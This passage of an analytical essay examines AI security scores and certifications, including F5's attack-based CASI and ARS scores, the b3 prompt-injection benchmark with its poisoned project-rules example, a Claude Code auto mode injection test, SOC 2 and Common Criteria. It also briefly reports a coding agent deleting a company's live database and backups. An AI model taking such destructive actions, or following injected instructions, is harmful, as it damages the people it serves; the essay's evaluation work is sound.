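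Some evidence comes from outside the rating companies. In 2022 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared Bitsight's data on many organisations with its own records of cyber incidents and found a statistically significant relationship. Marsh McLennan earns money from cyber insurance, but it also has a good reason to find out which ratings predict claims. In *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* (2021), the academics Choi and Johnson compared Bitsight ratings of US hospitals with reported data breaches. They found that low ratings went with a significant risk of a breach, estimated at 14 to 33 per cent in a given year.

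A convincing study has to use ratings from before each breach, because a company's rating may fall once the breach becomes public. It also has to test the rating formula on breaches that weren't used to design it. *A Deep Dive in Scoring Methodology* (2025) explains that SecurityScorecard weights each type of security issue by its relative breach risk. That is a better basis for weights than a committee's judgement, but a formula fitted to past breaches will appear to predict those same breaches well.

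Company size also complicates the comparison. A large company has more computers where a scanner can find faults, and it may also attract more attackers, so a rating could predict breaches mainly by identifying large companies. ISS STOXX scores companies from 300 to 850 on their risk of a serious incident in the next 12 months. It also reports the highest score a company could get given its industry and number of employees, so a reader can see how much of a low score comes from those two factors and how much from the company's security.

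Nobody could do a comparable study for RiskRubric yet. It covered only about 40 models at launch, and a developer may replace a model before a year of incidents has accumulated. Breaches also happen to particular systems rather than to models. The same model might answer questions about opening hours at one company and issue refunds at another, where a prompt injection could do much more damage. A popular model would also appear in more incident reports because more companies use it. Researchers would need to know which model and version each affected system used, what it had permission to do, and how many similar systems had no incident.

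The alliance could make such a study possible by keeping a public archive of every score with its date, model version and method version. In the meantime, independent testers could attack a sample of rated models with new prompts and see whether models with higher Security scores resist more of the attacks. This would test the scores only against simulated attacks, but it could produce results within weeks.

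## F5's scores from simulated attacks

F5, a US company that sells tools for running and protecting applications, attacks popular AI models every month and publishes two scores for each, both from 0 to 100. The Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI) rates how well a model resists prompt injection and jailbreaks. The Agentic Resistance Score (ARS) rates how well it withstands AI agents that attack it over many steps. Unlike RiskRubric's grades, neither score gives credit for what a model's maker discloses.

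F5 acquired the method when it bought CalypsoAI, an AI security company. F5 says it adds more than 10,000 new attack prompts to its library each month.

### What the two scores count

A plain attack success rate counts every successful attack equally. Ennis (2025), in *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard*, objects that this counts defeating a bicycle lock the same as compromising nuclear launch codes. The rate also doesn't show how much effort an attack took. One model may reveal sensitive information when simply asked, while another fails only under a coordinated attack by several AI agents. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent reduce their results to pass or fail rates that ignore severity.

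CASI therefore takes account of how severe and complex each attack is. F5 also looks for a model's "Defensive Breaking Point", the successful attack that needs the least effort and computing power. Like taking the minimum of System A's scores, this reflects an attacker's preference for the easiest way in. But the easiest attack found depends on how thoroughly F5 searches. If F5 keeps its old prompts and adds 10,000 more, an unchanged model's breaking point can only stay the same or fall.

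Weighting attacks by difficulty also requires judging how much worse it is to fail against an easy attack than a hard one. Suppose a tester tries 100 simple attacks and 100 complex ones on each of two models, and gives a penalty of 1 for each complex attack that succeeds.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple attacks that succeed | 2 | 10 |
| Complex attacks that succeed | 30 | 10 |
| Attack success rate | 16% | 10% |
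| Total penalty if each simple success counts 2 | 34 | 30 |
| Total penalty if each simple success counts 5 | 40 | 60 |

Model B looks safer if a successful simple attack counts twice as much as a successful complex one, but Model A looks safer once the ratio exceeds 2.5. Ratios of two and five are both defensible, because a shop's chatbot will mostly face casual misuse while a bank's may face organised criminals. F5 does not publish the weights it uses.

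For ARS, F5 uses its own product, AI Red Team, to direct groups of attacking agents that learn from the target's replies and adapt. The agents try, for example, to extract personal data or work out how the system is built. The score has three parts:

- Required Sophistication is the least ingenuity an attacker needs to break in.
- Defensive Endurance is how long the system holds out against a persistent attacker.
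- Counter-Intelligence is whether failed attacks reveal anything that would help a later one, such as how the filters work.

Counter-Intelligence distinguishes failed attacks that expose the filters from those that reveal nothing, whereas an attack success rate counts both the same. But it could also penalise a model for explaining its refusals to honest users.

A model can do well on one score and poorly on the other. F5's *The authority trap* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored 91.04 on ARS but only 58 on CASI, and averaged 16 per cent on capability tests. F5 concludes that buyers should treat these as separate signals. The model may have scored high on ARS because it is too weak to complete the steps of a complicated attack. If so, a buyer would be wrong to expect a more capable model with the same ARS to be equally safe.

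### What an outsider would need to recompute the scores

To recompute a CASI score, an outsider would need:

- the exact model version, its settings and any system prompt;
- the attack prompts, and how many times F5 ran each one;
- the rule or AI judge that decides whether an attack succeeded;
- the severity and complexity rating of each attack; and
- the weights and the formula.

For ARS, the outsider would also need the attacking agents, their instructions, their time and computing budgets, the simulated system they attack, and the rule for combining the three parts.

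F5 publishes definitions, monthly rankings and commentary. Its research arm, F5 Labs, also has a public repository that it says contains the "underlying data". But the metrics it lists there are mostly results: the two scores, the model's performance, a ratio of risk to performance, and the cost of security. An outsider would need the inputs to verify the scores. F5 Labs says it "weighted and aggregated" the outcomes of its attacks, but does not give the weights, the formula or the prompts.

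F5 has to decide whether to keep its attack prompts secret, and RiskRubric has the same choice with its scanners. If F5 published its prompts, developers could train their models to refuse them. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether a "successful" attack produced anything harmful, or whether the prompts happen to favor one developer's models. Permanent secrecy is harder to justify because F5 updates its prompts every month, and the ones it no longer uses don't need protection. It could publish each month's retired prompts and the models' replies a year later. Attested test runs, which use cryptography to prove how a test was run, could provide some assurance sooner.

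The updates also make it hard to tell why a score has changed. Between April and July 2026, one model lost more than 29 CASI points in a month, and another's score changed by more than 55 points over the period. F5 warns that providers can change a model's system prompt and safety filters without changing its name. This is a problem for buyers, but a new set of attack prompts could cause the same drop in score.

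The article that gives F5's CASI score for Qwen3.5-4B as 58 also gives it as 80, apparently from an earlier test. Anyone can download this model and keep an unchanged copy, so a silent update by its maker is a less likely explanation than it would be for a model that only its maker can run. F5 could separate the effect of a changed model from that of new prompts by running a fixed set of secret prompts every month alongside the new ones. A lower score on the fixed prompts would suggest that the model had changed.

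Like SandboxAQ, F5 has a commercial interest in the results. F5 (2026) also uses the press release for the leaderboards to promote AI Red Team and AI Guardrails, a product that filters a model's inputs and outputs. F5 therefore has a motive to make all models look vulnerable, but no obvious motive to favour one developer over another, unless a developer is also a customer. This is a better reason to doubt how low the scores are than to doubt the ranking.

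### A benchmark with a published method

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) disclosed much more about their test, the b3 benchmark, in *Breaking Agent Backbones*. They released the benchmark, a dataset and the evaluation code, which makes b3 easier for outsiders to check. Several of them have a commercial interest, as F5 does, because they work for Lakera, which also sells AI security. Others work for the UK government's AI Security Institute.

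The benchmark consists of "threat snapshots", each of which captures an AI agent at the moment an attack reaches its language model. A snapshot specifies everything the model sees, where in that input the attack goes, and how to score the result from 0 to 1. In one example, an attacker has altered a file of project rules that a coding assistant reads, to get a malicious package into the code. The scorer checks whether the model adds the package or plans to. A language model receives all the information it needs again at each step, so a tester can repeat this moment without building the rest of the agent.

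The team wrote ten snapshots, each with three levels of defence. The first level gives the model minimal security instructions. The second gives it more detailed instructions and, where relevant, additional harmless material to read. The third uses the minimal instructions but has the model check its own output. Players of an online game supplied 194,331 different attacks, and the team used attacks from this collection to test 34 models.

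Bazinska and colleagues ran each attack several times to allow for variation in the models' responses, and calculated bootstrap intervals to show how much a score might have varied by chance. A bootstrap draws results at random from those already collected, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size, then recalculates the score. This is repeated many times, and the middle 95 per cent of the recalculated scores is the interval. If two models score 0.30 and 0.33 and their intervals overlap heavily, a buyer has little reason to prefer one over the other. F5 reports CASI scores to two decimal places, such as 93.08, but its published explanations do not mention intervals.

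Bazinska and colleagues found that larger models were not consistently more secure, although models that reasoned longer before answering tended to be. F5 similarly found that a model's capability was a poor guide to its security.

A drawback of b3's openness is that developers can train their models on any attacks the team released. The attacks also stay the same whatever the model does. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that the best test is still a skilled person who adapts each attack to its target, which is too slow for dozens of models. F5 tries to automate this adaptation with its attacking agents. b3 also tests only the language model, not the permissions and filters around it. An outsider can check a b3 score more easily than an ARS, but ARS testing may be closer to how a determined attacker behaves.

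### AI agents that computed a score from written instructions

Publishing a method helps only if other people can follow it and get the same number. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, tested this with AI agents as the assessors. They had to calculate a Security Posture Score for models that make medical predictions, such as whether a patient will die in intensive care. The score is a weighted composite of four components:

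- how well the model's predictions withstand small, deliberate changes to a patient's data;
- how well it hides whether a particular patient's record was in its training data;
- how well its stated probabilities match what happens, so that about 70 per cent of patients with a predicted risk of 70 per cent die; and
- how many small steps it takes to push a record from one prediction to the opposite one.

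Each agent received a medical model, a set of patient data and step-by-step instructions, but no working code. It had 40 turns to write the tests, run them and report the score. Each agent assessed six medical models, three times each. The models' reference scores ranged from 55.60 to 90.41.

| AI agent | Runs that matched the reference score, within a set tolerance | Cost of all 18 runs |
|---|---|---|
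| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | $27 |

GPT-4o's failures included stopping before it had written a report, submitting an empty file and making an arithmetic error when it combined the components. Newer models have since overtaken all three models tested. The two successful agents needed less than a dollar per run, so computing cost is a weak reason not to let others check such a score. Checking one mainly requires a precise specification. Assessors using the Southampton questionnaire agreed less often, partly because they had to interpret each project's documents.

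This agreement does not show that the score measures security well. Eniolade devised the weights and says nobody has independently validated them. The component for stated probabilities has little to do with resisting attacks, so a hospital could improve its score by correcting those probabilities without making any attack harder. Two agents could also follow the instructions perfectly and agree on a score that is too high. Eniolade cites research showing that the test for leaked training data underestimates the leakage, and that the test for altered patient data does not use the strongest known attack.

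### Advance test plans and vendors' replies

Laboratories that test security products can make a test more accountable, without publishing every attack, by following a standard from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body. The standard covers how a laboratory plans a test and deals with the vendors whose products it examines. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) is a test plan written to that standard for products that screen the inputs and outputs of language models.

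The plan lists more than 20 scenarios, including direct prompt injection, attacks hidden in documents and attempts to extract confidential data. It gives the aim of each attack but not the exact prompts. It also includes a test for false alarms, so a product can't get a good result by blocking everything. Other sections cover the vendors under consideration, the timetable, funding, opting out and attestations. Publishing the plan before the test makes it much harder for a laboratory to drop a scenario because a paying vendor did badly on it.

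Vendors can review and dispute their results before the final report comes out. A vendor knows its own product and may notice that the laboratory set it up incorrectly. But a vendor has no reason to report mistakes in its favour. Suppose a laboratory wrongly records five blocked attacks as successful and five successful attacks as blocked. The errors cancel out, and the total is correct. If the vendor then gets only the first five corrected, the product's score is too high. The laboratory could reduce this bias by rechecking a random sample of the attacks it recorded as blocked.

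Opting out could also distort the published results if vendors could withdraw after seeing their scores, because readers would mostly see good ones. It does little harm if vendors have to decide before testing. A plan can follow AMTSO's standard and still test the wrong things, since SecureIQLab takes sole responsibility for the plan's content.

SecureIQLab's *Cloud WAAP F5 CyberRisk Report 2024* (2024) scored F5's web application protection at 98.54 per cent after thousands of simulated attacks, in a test that followed AMTSO's standards. F5's explanations of its own leaderboards do not mention an advance plan for each round or a right of reply for the companies whose models it ranks. F5 could introduce both while keeping its prompts secret.

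### What zero successful attacks can show

Sometimes a test finds no successful attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which can run commands on a programmer's computer. In auto mode, an automated check blocks risky actions, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic commissioned the test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

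The true success rate could still be above zero. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of succeeding, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. This bound is roughly 3/n.

| What counts as independent | Number | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every run | 720 | About 0.4% |
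| Only the scenarios | 72 | About 4% |

The higher bound may be closer to the truth, because ten runs of one scenario repeat the same attack. A model that detects a trick once will probably detect it again. If each scenario either always worked or never worked, the repeats would add no information, and the effective sample size would be the 72 scenarios.

In the same test, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in a comparable mode of OpenAI's coding agent, succeeded in 42 of 720 runs (5.83 per cent). A breakdown of these successes by scenario could help to show which bound is more realistic. The repeats added little if all 42 successes came from five or six scenarios, but the runs were closer to independent if each success came from a different scenario. The breakdown would answer this question for GPT-5.6 Sol and give some indication for the Claude models.

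Even at the lower bound, a success rate of 0.4 per cent, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The test also provides little evidence about what auto mode adds. Without auto mode or any other additional safeguard, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded an average of 0.09 per cent of the time. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a drop from two to none could easily be due to chance.

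Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs did not show Anthropic the scenarios, so the company could not prepare for them. But the testers had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and a real attacker could adapt an attack to the current one. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that in August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger succeeded in most attempts on a small sample. His result is compatible with the earlier test's zero successes, because a new attack can work most of the time even if all 72 old ones fail.

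Anthropic reports a less favourable result from a different test, in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to see whether auto mode's check would catch them. The check missed 12 per cent of the attacks at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic had strengthened it. Apollo was testing one layer of defence with attacks designed to find its faults, so Anthropic rightly warns against reading the 7 per cent as the miss rate in ordinary use, and the same caution applies to the zero.

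The formula works for any set of runs with no failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 calculated the clinical security score correctly in all 18 runs, but its true failure rate could be as high as 15 per cent even if the runs were independent.

### The argument that AI can have no security meter

BIML argues in *No Security Meter for AI* that better statistics will not fix such scores. Its argument begins with benchmarks of AI capability, which it considers broken because developers can train on published questions and because the tests measure narrow performance instead of the broader ability they are supposed to represent. In a separate review, researchers from the AI Security Institute and several universities also found weaknesses in more than 440 benchmarks, according to Quinn, a reporter for the technology site DIGIT.

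A good benchmark may still be possible despite the many bad ones. The same researchers produced a checklist for designing better tests. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) likewise identifies three classes of weakness in tests of AI agents that do security work, and proposes countermeasures. It recommends treating a benchmark with the same suspicion as any other system that someone claims is secure.

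BIML's next premise is that security depends on the whole system. A model may be good at security tasks, such as finding flaws in code, and still be easy to attack. F5's own research supports the point about the whole system. It examined an incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database and the backups. The damage depended on what the agent had permission to do, which a CASI score for the model would not measure. This is a strong objection to using a model's score as the score of a product built on it, but a much weaker objection to using scores to compare two models for the same job.

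In 1998, according to BIML, software security specialists concentrated on one common type of programming error and on trying to break into finished programs. BIML sees today's focus on prompt injection and simulated attacks as the same early stage for AI. Software specialists later learned to examine the code and then the design, and eventually began to assess how organisations build software. They never found a single number for how secure a program is, and BIML expects that no one will find one for AI either.

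BIML's example of the later approach is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which records organisations' security activities so that others can compare their own. Gary McGraw, a co-founder of BIML, helped to create it. The fifteenth edition covered 121 organisations in eight industries, according to its publisher, the software security company Black Duck. BriefGlance's *AI and Regulations Redefine Application Security Priorities in BSIMM16 Report* says that the next edition covered 111 organisations and found a 30 per cent increase in the use of software ingredient lists.

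BIML concludes that organisations should clean up their AI training data and adopt good assurance processes, while accepting that they will still have no way to measure security. This advice is sensible, but it does not avoid the problem of validity. BSIMM shows which security activities are common, and a common activity may do little to stop attacks. Counts of security activities, like CASI scores, therefore need evidence that they predict real breaches.

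NIST (2026) partly supports BIML. It announced a mathematical proof that extends the reasoning behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented the proof as support for continually monitoring and updating AI security. This is a reason to distrust any score presented as permanent, but it is also a reason to test more often, which F5 already does.

The best reply to BIML is that buyers have to choose a model anyway, and an imperfect comparison may be better than none. Kunal Anand, F5's chief product officer, calls it negligent to put unverified models into critical infrastructure. In F5's latest tests, leading models of similar capability scored from 16.25 to 93.08 on CASI. Different prompts or weights might change both scores considerably, but a gap that wide is still a good reason to investigate the lower-scoring model before using it.

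Better methods can make such comparisons more reliable. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) checks its automated judge against human decisions and keeps records so that others can reproduce the results. Its "Resilience Gap" is the difference between a model's scores in ordinary use and under attack. Some models had unexpected gaps near or below zero. Readers need both original scores to interpret the gap, because a model that behaves badly in half of ordinary conversations and half of attacks has a gap of zero but is not secure.

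The reply works for choosing between models, where the buyer needs to know only how they rank, but not for deciding whether the best one is secure enough. That would require the kind of meter that BIML says does not exist. F5 partly accepts this limit by calling its scores "comparative measures, not permanent safety certifications".

Even the order of F5's rankings needs checking against someone else's attacks. A researcher could compare how F5 and b3 rank the models they both tested, matching versions and dates as closely as possible. If the rankings differ substantially, a buyer's choice may depend more on which test they read than on which model is harder to attack.

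## SOC 2 reports, Common Criteria certificates and their AI counterparts

Buyers of ordinary software and online services seldom see a security score. Many get a SOC 2 report instead, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's safeguards. Some governments and large buyers ask for a Common Criteria certificate, which a certifying authority issues after a laboratory has examined one version of a product. Both methods have detailed rules about evidence and who may examine it, and neither produces an overall score. Several AI certificates now borrow from both methods and share some of their faults.

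### One SOC 2 examination from start to finish

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC reports, which date from 2011. For a recent report on Discourse (2026), which hosts online discussion forums, the audit firm Schellman examined the company's security from June 2025 to May 2026. This is a Type 2 report, which covers how well safeguards worked over a period. A Type 1 report covers only their design on a single date.

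Discourse's managers first wrote a description of the service, including its servers, software, staff, procedures and data, and what the company promises its customers. They then formally asserted that the description was accurate and that the safeguards had worked throughout the year. The auditor examines this assertion.

For a SOC 2 report, an auditor judges a company's controls against the AICPA's trust services criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Discourse's report covers only security. The criteria are general, so each company decides which controls meet them. One criterion is that a company monitors its systems for signs of attack. Discourse's controls for this include monitoring software and a yearly penetration test, in which outside specialists try to break in.

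Schellman tested the controls by questioning staff, watching them work and inspecting records. For example, it looked for a completed background check on each new employee in a sample, and for evidence that someone had approved each sampled software change before release. Where possible, it drew these samples from lists generated by Discourse's systems, which makes it harder for a company to leave out awkward cases.

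Schellman describes how it chose its samples but not how large they were. The size matters, as it did in the test of Claude Code that found no successful attacks, because a sample without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If an auditor checks 25 changes and all had approval, as many as about 11 per cent of all changes could still lack it.

Some tests found failures, which auditors call exceptions. Discourse's staff were supposed to review access to its systems every quarter, but they missed the review in two of the four quarters that Schellman sampled. They also missed two of four reviews of who could enter the data centres. The managers responded that they had set up automatic alerts, and Schellman gave no opinion on that response.

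Schellman nevertheless concluded, with reasonable assurance, that the controls had operated effectively "in all material respects". An auditor can conclude this despite exceptions because other controls may make up for the one that failed. For instance, closing departing employees' accounts promptly leaves less for a quarterly review to catch. But Schellman did not explain in its opinion why it considered the missed reviews immaterial, and a buyer who read only the opinion would not know about them. The full report is much more informative than the totals that defence contractors file, because it shows which controls failed.

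The report provides little direct evidence of how well Discourse would withstand an attack. Schellman inspected the penetration testers' report, the managers' review of it and their plans for fixing the problems, but did not try to break in itself. A reader can be fairly confident that a penetration test took place, but the entry for this control does not indicate how many weaknesses the testers found or how serious they were.

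### What a SOC 2 report leaves out

A company can get a favourable opinion on a small part of its business. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, handles confidential information about unreleased models. Its *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) covers the platform where METR runs its evaluations, but not the separate environments where its developers experiment. It also excludes the controls at Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform. Such exclusions are common, and METR discloses them, but a buyer who sees only "SOC 2" on a website wouldn't know about them.

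The METR report also does not cover whether staff followed the controls, because it is a Type 1 report and assesses only their design as of August 1, 2025. If Discourse had commissioned a Type 1 report, the auditor could have approved its plan for quarterly access reviews without finding out that staff had missed half of them.

A report can also remain in use long after the period it covers. According to a notice in Iterative's *A Type 2 Independent Service Auditor’s Report on Controls Relevant To Security* (2024), a company may display the AICPA's SOC logo for 12 months from the date of the report. METR's auditor signed its report on December 16, 2025, so METR could display the logo for more than 16 months after the only day the auditor examined.

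The AICPA regards a SOC 2 report as an opinion rather than a certificate, as one of its vice-presidents explained on a Journal of Accountancy podcast. The report is meant for readers who know enough about the service to interpret it. In its report on Discourse, Schellman warns other readers that they may not rely on it. Turning such a report into a tick on a vendor's website, or into points in a composite score, removes the detail that its intended readers need.

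### One Common Criteria evaluation

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard that applies to products rather than companies. A manufacturer that wants a certificate for a device that protects an office network, for example, first writes a security target. This document names the exact version of the device, the threats it should resist, its security functions and the conditions it assumes, such as a locked server room. It also states the evaluation assurance level (EAL) the manufacturer is seeking, from 1 to 7.

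The manufacturer then hires a laboratory licensed by a national certification scheme. The evaluators read the design documents and user instructions, check how the manufacturer controls changes, repeat some of its tests and run their own. Higher levels require more evidence and closer study.

| Level | Examples of what evaluators examine | Attacks the device must withstand |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 to EAL3 | Functions and, from EAL2, the basic design | Up to 9 points |
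| EAL4 | Also the detailed design and some source code | Up to 13 points |
| EAL5 | Also more structured design descriptions | Up to 19 points |
| EAL6 and EAL7 | Also mathematical models of the security rules or design | Up to 24 points |

In the vulnerability analysis, the evaluators look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. They rate the difficulty of each attack by adding points for five factors.

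| Factor | This attack | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to two weeks | 2 |
| Skill | One expert | 6 |
| Inside knowledge | Restricted design documents | 3 |
| Access to the device | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 |
| Total | | 12 |

The device fails at EAL4, which requires it to withstand attacks rated up to 13 points. It could still pass at EAL2, where exploiting the same weakness is considered too difficult for the attackers it must withstand. If the attack also needed specialised equipment, which adds 4 points, the total would be 16 and the device could pass at EAL4 too.

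This sum has some of the same problems as OWASP's formula for AI agents, but the evaluators use it only to decide whether a particular attack counts against the product. They don't add up the results to score the whole product.

Finally, the certifying authority (in Germany, the federal cybersecurity agency, BSI) reviews the laboratory's work. If satisfied, it issues a certificate and a report explaining what the evaluation covered. This review is an important safeguard because the manufacturer pays the laboratory. In a SOC 2 examination, no public authority reviews the auditor's work before the report goes to customers.

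The assurance level describes how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product, not how secure it is. A simple device certified at EAL2 may be harder to attack than a complicated one certified at EAL4, and the two may claim to protect against different threats. The US scheme no longer evaluates products against assurance levels. It requires each product to meet a profile, which is a set of requirements for its type of product.

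### Certified products with serious weaknesses

Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002. The profile it followed assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and required protection only against accidental or casual attempts to break in. In August 2003 the Blaster worm infected large numbers of computers running Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The certificate wasn't false, since it excluded determined attackers, but many buyers who saw "EAL4" probably did not read the assumptions.

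The certificate also applied only to Windows 2000 with a particular service pack and one extra fix. An organisation that installed later security patches would have been safer but no longer on the certified version. Manufacturers can have a certificate extended to an updated product, but this takes time and money. European certificates under the current scheme can be valid for up to five years, during which researchers may discover many new attacks.

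Even the most demanding evaluations can miss a flaw. In 2024 Thomas Roche, of the French security company NinjaLab, showed how to copy the secret key from a YubiKey 5, a device used to log in to accounts. The flaw, in software from the chip maker Infineon, had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis. An attacker needed physical access to the device and roughly €10,000 of equipment, so the chips were still hard to attack, but the evaluators were supposed to consider skilled attackers with such equipment.

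Applying Common Criteria to AI products would be difficult because they change so often. Westcott's count of Codex releases averages almost three a day. A certificate for one version would be out of date before the laboratory finished evaluating it. Common Criteria's vulnerability analysis would be easier to apply, because testers can repeat attacks on each new version, but most AI certificates don't require the examiner to attempt any attacks.

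### What AI certificates and standards cover

| Scheme | Subject | Examiner | Frequency | Does the examiner attack the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Certification body | Every three years, with yearly checks in between | No |
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | Answers to a security questionnaire | The organisation itself | Yearly | No |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and the questionnaire | Certification body, plus an automated check of the answers | Follows the ISO certificate | No |
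| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and its safeguards | Accredited auditor and technical testers | Yearly audit, with tests at least quarterly | Yes |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | An AI system's security from design to retirement | None specified | No fixed cycle | Developers must test; outside testers are only recommended |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. It lists 38 controls, and the organisation has to justify leaving any out. Auditors first check whether the organisation has the required documents and then whether its staff follow them. The auditors may ask for evidence that the organisation tested a model, but they do not need to attack the model themselves. An organisation could find that its system is vulnerable to prompt injection, formally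 accept the risk and still get a certificate.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, governs the certification bodies and covers what their auditors need to know about AI and how long an audit should take. It was published in July 2025, six months after Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so the earliest certificates predate it. General rules for certification bodies already applied. They bar a body from certifying a management system it recently helped design, though the audited organisation still pays for the audit.

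The Cloud Security Alliance, which also publishes RiskRubric, launched STAR for AI in October 2025. At Level 1, an organisation answers a questionnaire based on the alliance's list of AI security controls and publishes the answers. At launch, Level 2 required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the organisation's AI management system and a satisfactory result from an AI tool that assesses the answers. The tool can detect vague or incomplete answers, but it cannot verify that a detailed answer is true. It is therefore fair to call Level 2 a third-party assessment of the management system, but less fair to call it one of the questionnaire answers.

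The alliance has since published more demanding instructions for auditors. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells them to obtain a full list of the models a company developed or changed during the audit period and compare it with training logs and deployment records. They then take a sample of models and confirm that each went through adversarial testing before release. This comparison is a good safeguard because a company could otherwise leave an untested model off the list.

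The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) similarly has auditors confirm that security tests cover prompt injection and that someone fixes the problems. It also has them check whether existing SOC 2 or STAR reports covered AI-specific risks. Under both documents, the auditor confirms that someone tested attacks on the AI but doesn't repeat the test, much as Schellman did with Discourse's penetration test. This is reasonable if the testers are skilled and independent, but the audit result depends heavily on their work.

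AIUC-1 is closer to a Common Criteria evaluation, because testers attack the agent. The certificate lasts 12 months, and the company must pass further tests at least every quarter to keep it. The tests cover the agent as customers use it, including its tools and filters, so they are more relevant to a buyer than a score for the underlying model. Three months is still a long time for a product that changes every week. A buyer would also need to see the attack success rate, because the certificate doesn't show whether the agent barely passed or resisted every attack.

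The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which created AIUC-1, also arranges insurance for AI agents. This could encourage accurate testing, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. But it could also encourage lenient standards if the company earns more from issuing many certificates than it loses through claims. Claims data could eventually show whether certified agents cause fewer losses, which would be better evidence than any of these schemes now offers.

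In Europe, the standards body ETSI has published EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI systems. It requires developers to test a system's security before release, but only recommends that they use independent testers. Two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been working on a standard, prEN 18282, to support the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's AI Act. For high-risk systems, these requirements include measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a model.

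A product that follows an officially recognised European standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the company may assess its own compliance, so a buyer cannot assume that an outsider has tested the system. A detailed standard would give regulators firmer grounds to challenge a false assessment.

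### The allegations against Delve

Nearly all of these examiners depend on fees from the organisations they examine, as do the private assessors in the Pentagon's CMMC programme. Software companies have added another conflict of interest in the SOC 2 market. They sell tools that can save customers a lot of work by collecting evidence automatically, and they often refer those customers to audit firms. An auditor that gets most of its clients from one software company may be reluctant to fail that company's customers.

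Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) warns auditors about several arrangements with software companies. Some companies sell the audit as part of a package and set the auditor's fee. Others set the deadline or have a contractual right to sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client. One type of contract requires the auditor to pay the software company for access to the evidence.

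In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* quoted Terry O'Brien of Schellman describing some firms' reports as "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". Schellman competes with cheaper audit firms, so it has a commercial reason to criticise them. But a month later, a customer of one software company made much more specific accusations.

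The company was Delve, a start-up that promised to get customers through audits quickly with the help of AI. An anonymous post, *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), alleged that the company supplied fabricated evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never happened. It also alleged that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance and that the auditors approved them without real checks. The post cited a leaked spreadsheet, leaked audit reports and the experiences of several customers.

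The author also alleges that their company could publish a web page listing its security measures before doing any of the work. The page mentioned a penetration test, but the company had only had an automated scan. The author says Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations while adding a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if everything else had been free, the testers would have received at most $30 an hour.

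Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies the main accusations. The company says that it does not issue reports and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and reach their own conclusions. It describes the prepared minutes and policies as templates that customers are responsible for correcting. It also argues that reports resemble one another because customers use standard sets of controls.

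That last argument is partly right. The reports on Discourse and METR come from different audit firms, but whole passages of the two opinions are nearly identical. The AICPA encourages some consistency by publishing a model, *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023). Similar wording in the opinion is therefore weak evidence of fraud. Identical risk assessments, samples and test results for very different companies would be much harder to explain.

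The central question is whether the auditors did the tests. Delve says customers receive a draft report to edit before the auditors test the controls. The description of the service can be drafted at that stage, since the customer is responsible for it, but nobody can honestly write the test results before the tests. The auditors' working papers should show what they examined and when, and would be better evidence than either the leaked reports or Delve's denial.

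Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that customers including Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x responded to the accusations by announcing moves to competing platforms. In April, Delve's chief operating officer confirmed that the company had "parted ways" with Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*. These decisions show that the accusations damaged Delve's reputation, but they don't establish whether the accusations were true, and no court appears to have ruled on them.

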